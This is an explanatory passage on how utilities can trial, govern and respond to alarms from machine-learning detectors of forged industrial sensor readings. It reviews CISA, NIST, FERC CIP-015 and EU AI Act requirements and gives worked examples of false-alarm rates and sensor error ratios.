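A vendor may offer to run a detector remotely. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the outside system permanent access to that network. They also suggest asking the vendor whether the product works without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can switch off its AI features. Stouffer and colleagues add that outside analysts need experience with industrial systems, and that a company holding monitoring data from many sites is an attractive target for attackers.

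### A trial without authority over equipment

A new detector should first run on a copy of the live readings, with no means of sending commands. Stouffer and colleagues similarly recommend testing network sensors away from the plant, then installing them in a learning mode and adjusting them to real traffic. During the trial, engineers can compare each alarm with the maintenance log. They can also add forged readings to the copy without affecting the plant.

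If false alarms arrive at random and a detector raises none in three weeks, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one a week, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one a month takes about three months without a false alarm. A trial from May to July still wouldn't cover winter conditions, so the engineers should keep reviewing the detector's alarms for a full year.

The trial should also cover failure of the detector. A detector that has stopped working raises no alarms, so staff can easily mistake the failure for normal operation. The screen should show when the detector last processed a reading, and staff should practise running the plant without it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise setting performance limits below which the plant goes back to its non-AI systems.

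### Who may change the detector

Retraining can teach a detector to accept an attack, so no one person should be able to both retrain a detector and approve the new version. A process engineer can use maintenance records and manual measurements to confirm that the new training data are genuine. A second person can then compare the old and new versions on the same stored test set of normal readings and forgeries. The operator should keep the old version in case the new one does worse in use.

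Changes to the threshold need the same approval. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that if someone manipulates the training data or the model, or if thresholds gradually shift, the detector may keep producing plausible results but no longer provide any security. At a small utility, the vendor could propose a change and the plant operator approve it.

To investigate an alarm months later, engineers need the readings, the detector's output, the threshold and the version of the model. Storing these takes little space. At 8 bytes each, 186 readings every four seconds add up to about 12 gigabytes a year. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend logging the AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them from those of a person or another machine.

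An intruder who can edit these records can hide an attack or contaminate the next round of training. The operator should therefore keep a copy on a server that accounts on the control network can't alter. The operator should also restrict access to that copy, because a detailed history of the plant would help an intruder plan a forgery.

### What the operator does on an alarm

A written procedure might have five steps:

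1. Check that the detector is working, and look for maintenance or line switching that would explain the alarm.
2. Find the readings that contributed most to it.
3. Compare them with a source that doesn't pass through the same controller, such as a gauge on the tank or a call to the substation.
4. If they disagree, stop relying on the suspect readings and follow the manual operating procedure for that part of the plant.
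5. Save the readings and logs before restarting any device, and record the cause once someone has found it.

For the second step, Zografopoulos and colleagues compare each sensor's present error with its usual one:

ratio_i = e_i / (ē_i + ε)

Here e_i is the squared error for sensor i, ē_i is its average during normal operation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a flow sensor's error is 0.50 and normally averages 0.40, while a level sensor's error is 0.09 and normally averages 0.01. The flow sensor has the larger error, but its ratio is 1.25, compared with 9 for the level sensor, so the operator should look at the level sensor first. The higher ratio doesn't prove that the level sensor is the forged one, because a false reading can also raise the errors of related sensors.

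The fourth step requires practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

If the detector can shut equipment down by itself, a false alarm would do real damage. In the three-bus loop, opening the line between buses 1 and 3 raises the flow on the line between buses 1 and 2 from 0.3 to 0.8. If the second line can carry only 0.6, disconnecting the first unnecessarily overloads it, and its own protection may then disconnect it as well. With one false alarm a week and one attack a year, the detector would also cause 52 needless shutdowns for each useful one. An intruder could also trigger the alarm on purpose to cut off supply.

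Conventional safety systems, with fixed limits that engineers have tested, should handle hazards that develop too fast for a person to respond. The learned detector can automatically take harmless actions, such as saving more detailed data or calling a second engineer.

### Evidence from working utilities

Utilities seem to have published very little about how machine-learning detectors of forged readings perform in service. Zhang and colleagues name several projects that apply machine learning to real grids for other purposes. The iTesla project, for example, developed a tool that helps European operators judge whether the grid would remain stable after a disturbance. Researchers validated a similar method on Entergy's system in New Orleans.

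NIST has demonstrated behavioural anomaly detection for manufacturers, which shows that such products can work with industrial equipment but not how they perform over years at a utility. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC describes an AI project to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, but the example is fictional.

Slightly more is known about network monitoring, which looks for unusual traffic instead of implausible readings. The security company Dragos reports in *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) that only 46% of the industrial environments it assessed had adequate network monitoring. Dragos sells such monitoring, and the sites it assessed may not be typical. Still, if many operators lack even network monitoring, probably few run well-maintained detectors of forged readings.

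The most useful field report would give the number of alarms over at least a year, what caused them, how long staff spent on them, and every change to the model. A utility could publish these figures without revealing the detector's design. Zografopoulos and colleagues also want researchers to measure whether a detector helps to maintain service, contain an attack and recover from it, since a high detection rate doesn't by itself show that it does.

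### What official guidance and law ask for

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners is voluntary. It recommends anomaly detection for monitoring both the plant and the AI system itself. In the plant, operators can start with fixed limits and move to detecting more complicated faults as they gain experience. For the AI system, they can use a method such as a statistical check for unusual outputs. The agencies also tell operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with how often real events occur, which is the base-rate calculation described earlier, but they don't give an acceptable false-alarm rate. Companies that sell anomaly detection, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the document.

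The agencies are firmer about large language models (the technology behind chatbots), which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments.

Stouffer and colleagues discuss anomaly detection mainly as part of network monitoring. They advise operators to base alarm thresholds on normal network traffic and process behaviour, and to have people who know the industrial system help interpret alerts. Some events that would suggest an intrusion in an office network are routine in a plant. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on behavioural anomaly detection, machine learning and digital twins (simulations kept in step with a real installation).

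FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) approved a binding standard for North American grid operators. They must detect and evaluate anomalous activity inside their protected networks, keep the related data, and protect those data from unauthorised deletion or changes. The standard covers control systems whose failure would have a high impact on the grid, and medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach. It doesn't cover water utilities or local electricity distribution.

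The standard covers network activity, not whether the readings are true, and doesn't require machine learning. This monitoring could reveal an unknown device or an intruder moving between computers, but it could easily miss a compromised meter that sends false values in the usual format at the usual times. An operator can therefore comply with the standard and still need the physical checks described here.

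FERC, the US energy regulator, approved an expanded version, CIP-015-2, in August 2026. It also covers systems that control electronic and physical access, such as firewalls and door-access servers. According to Dragos, the original standard becomes enforceable at control centres on October 1, 2028. The new version replaces it a year later and applies in full from October 1, 2031.

The EU AI Act has no separate rules for anomaly detectors, but it classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its introductory text gives water-pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A detector sold only to find forged readings is therefore probably not high-risk, but one that also protects equipment or people from dangerous faults may be.

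High-risk systems must keep logs, allow human oversight and, where appropriate, include protection against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. An amendment has postponed these duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery, the date is August 2, 2028.
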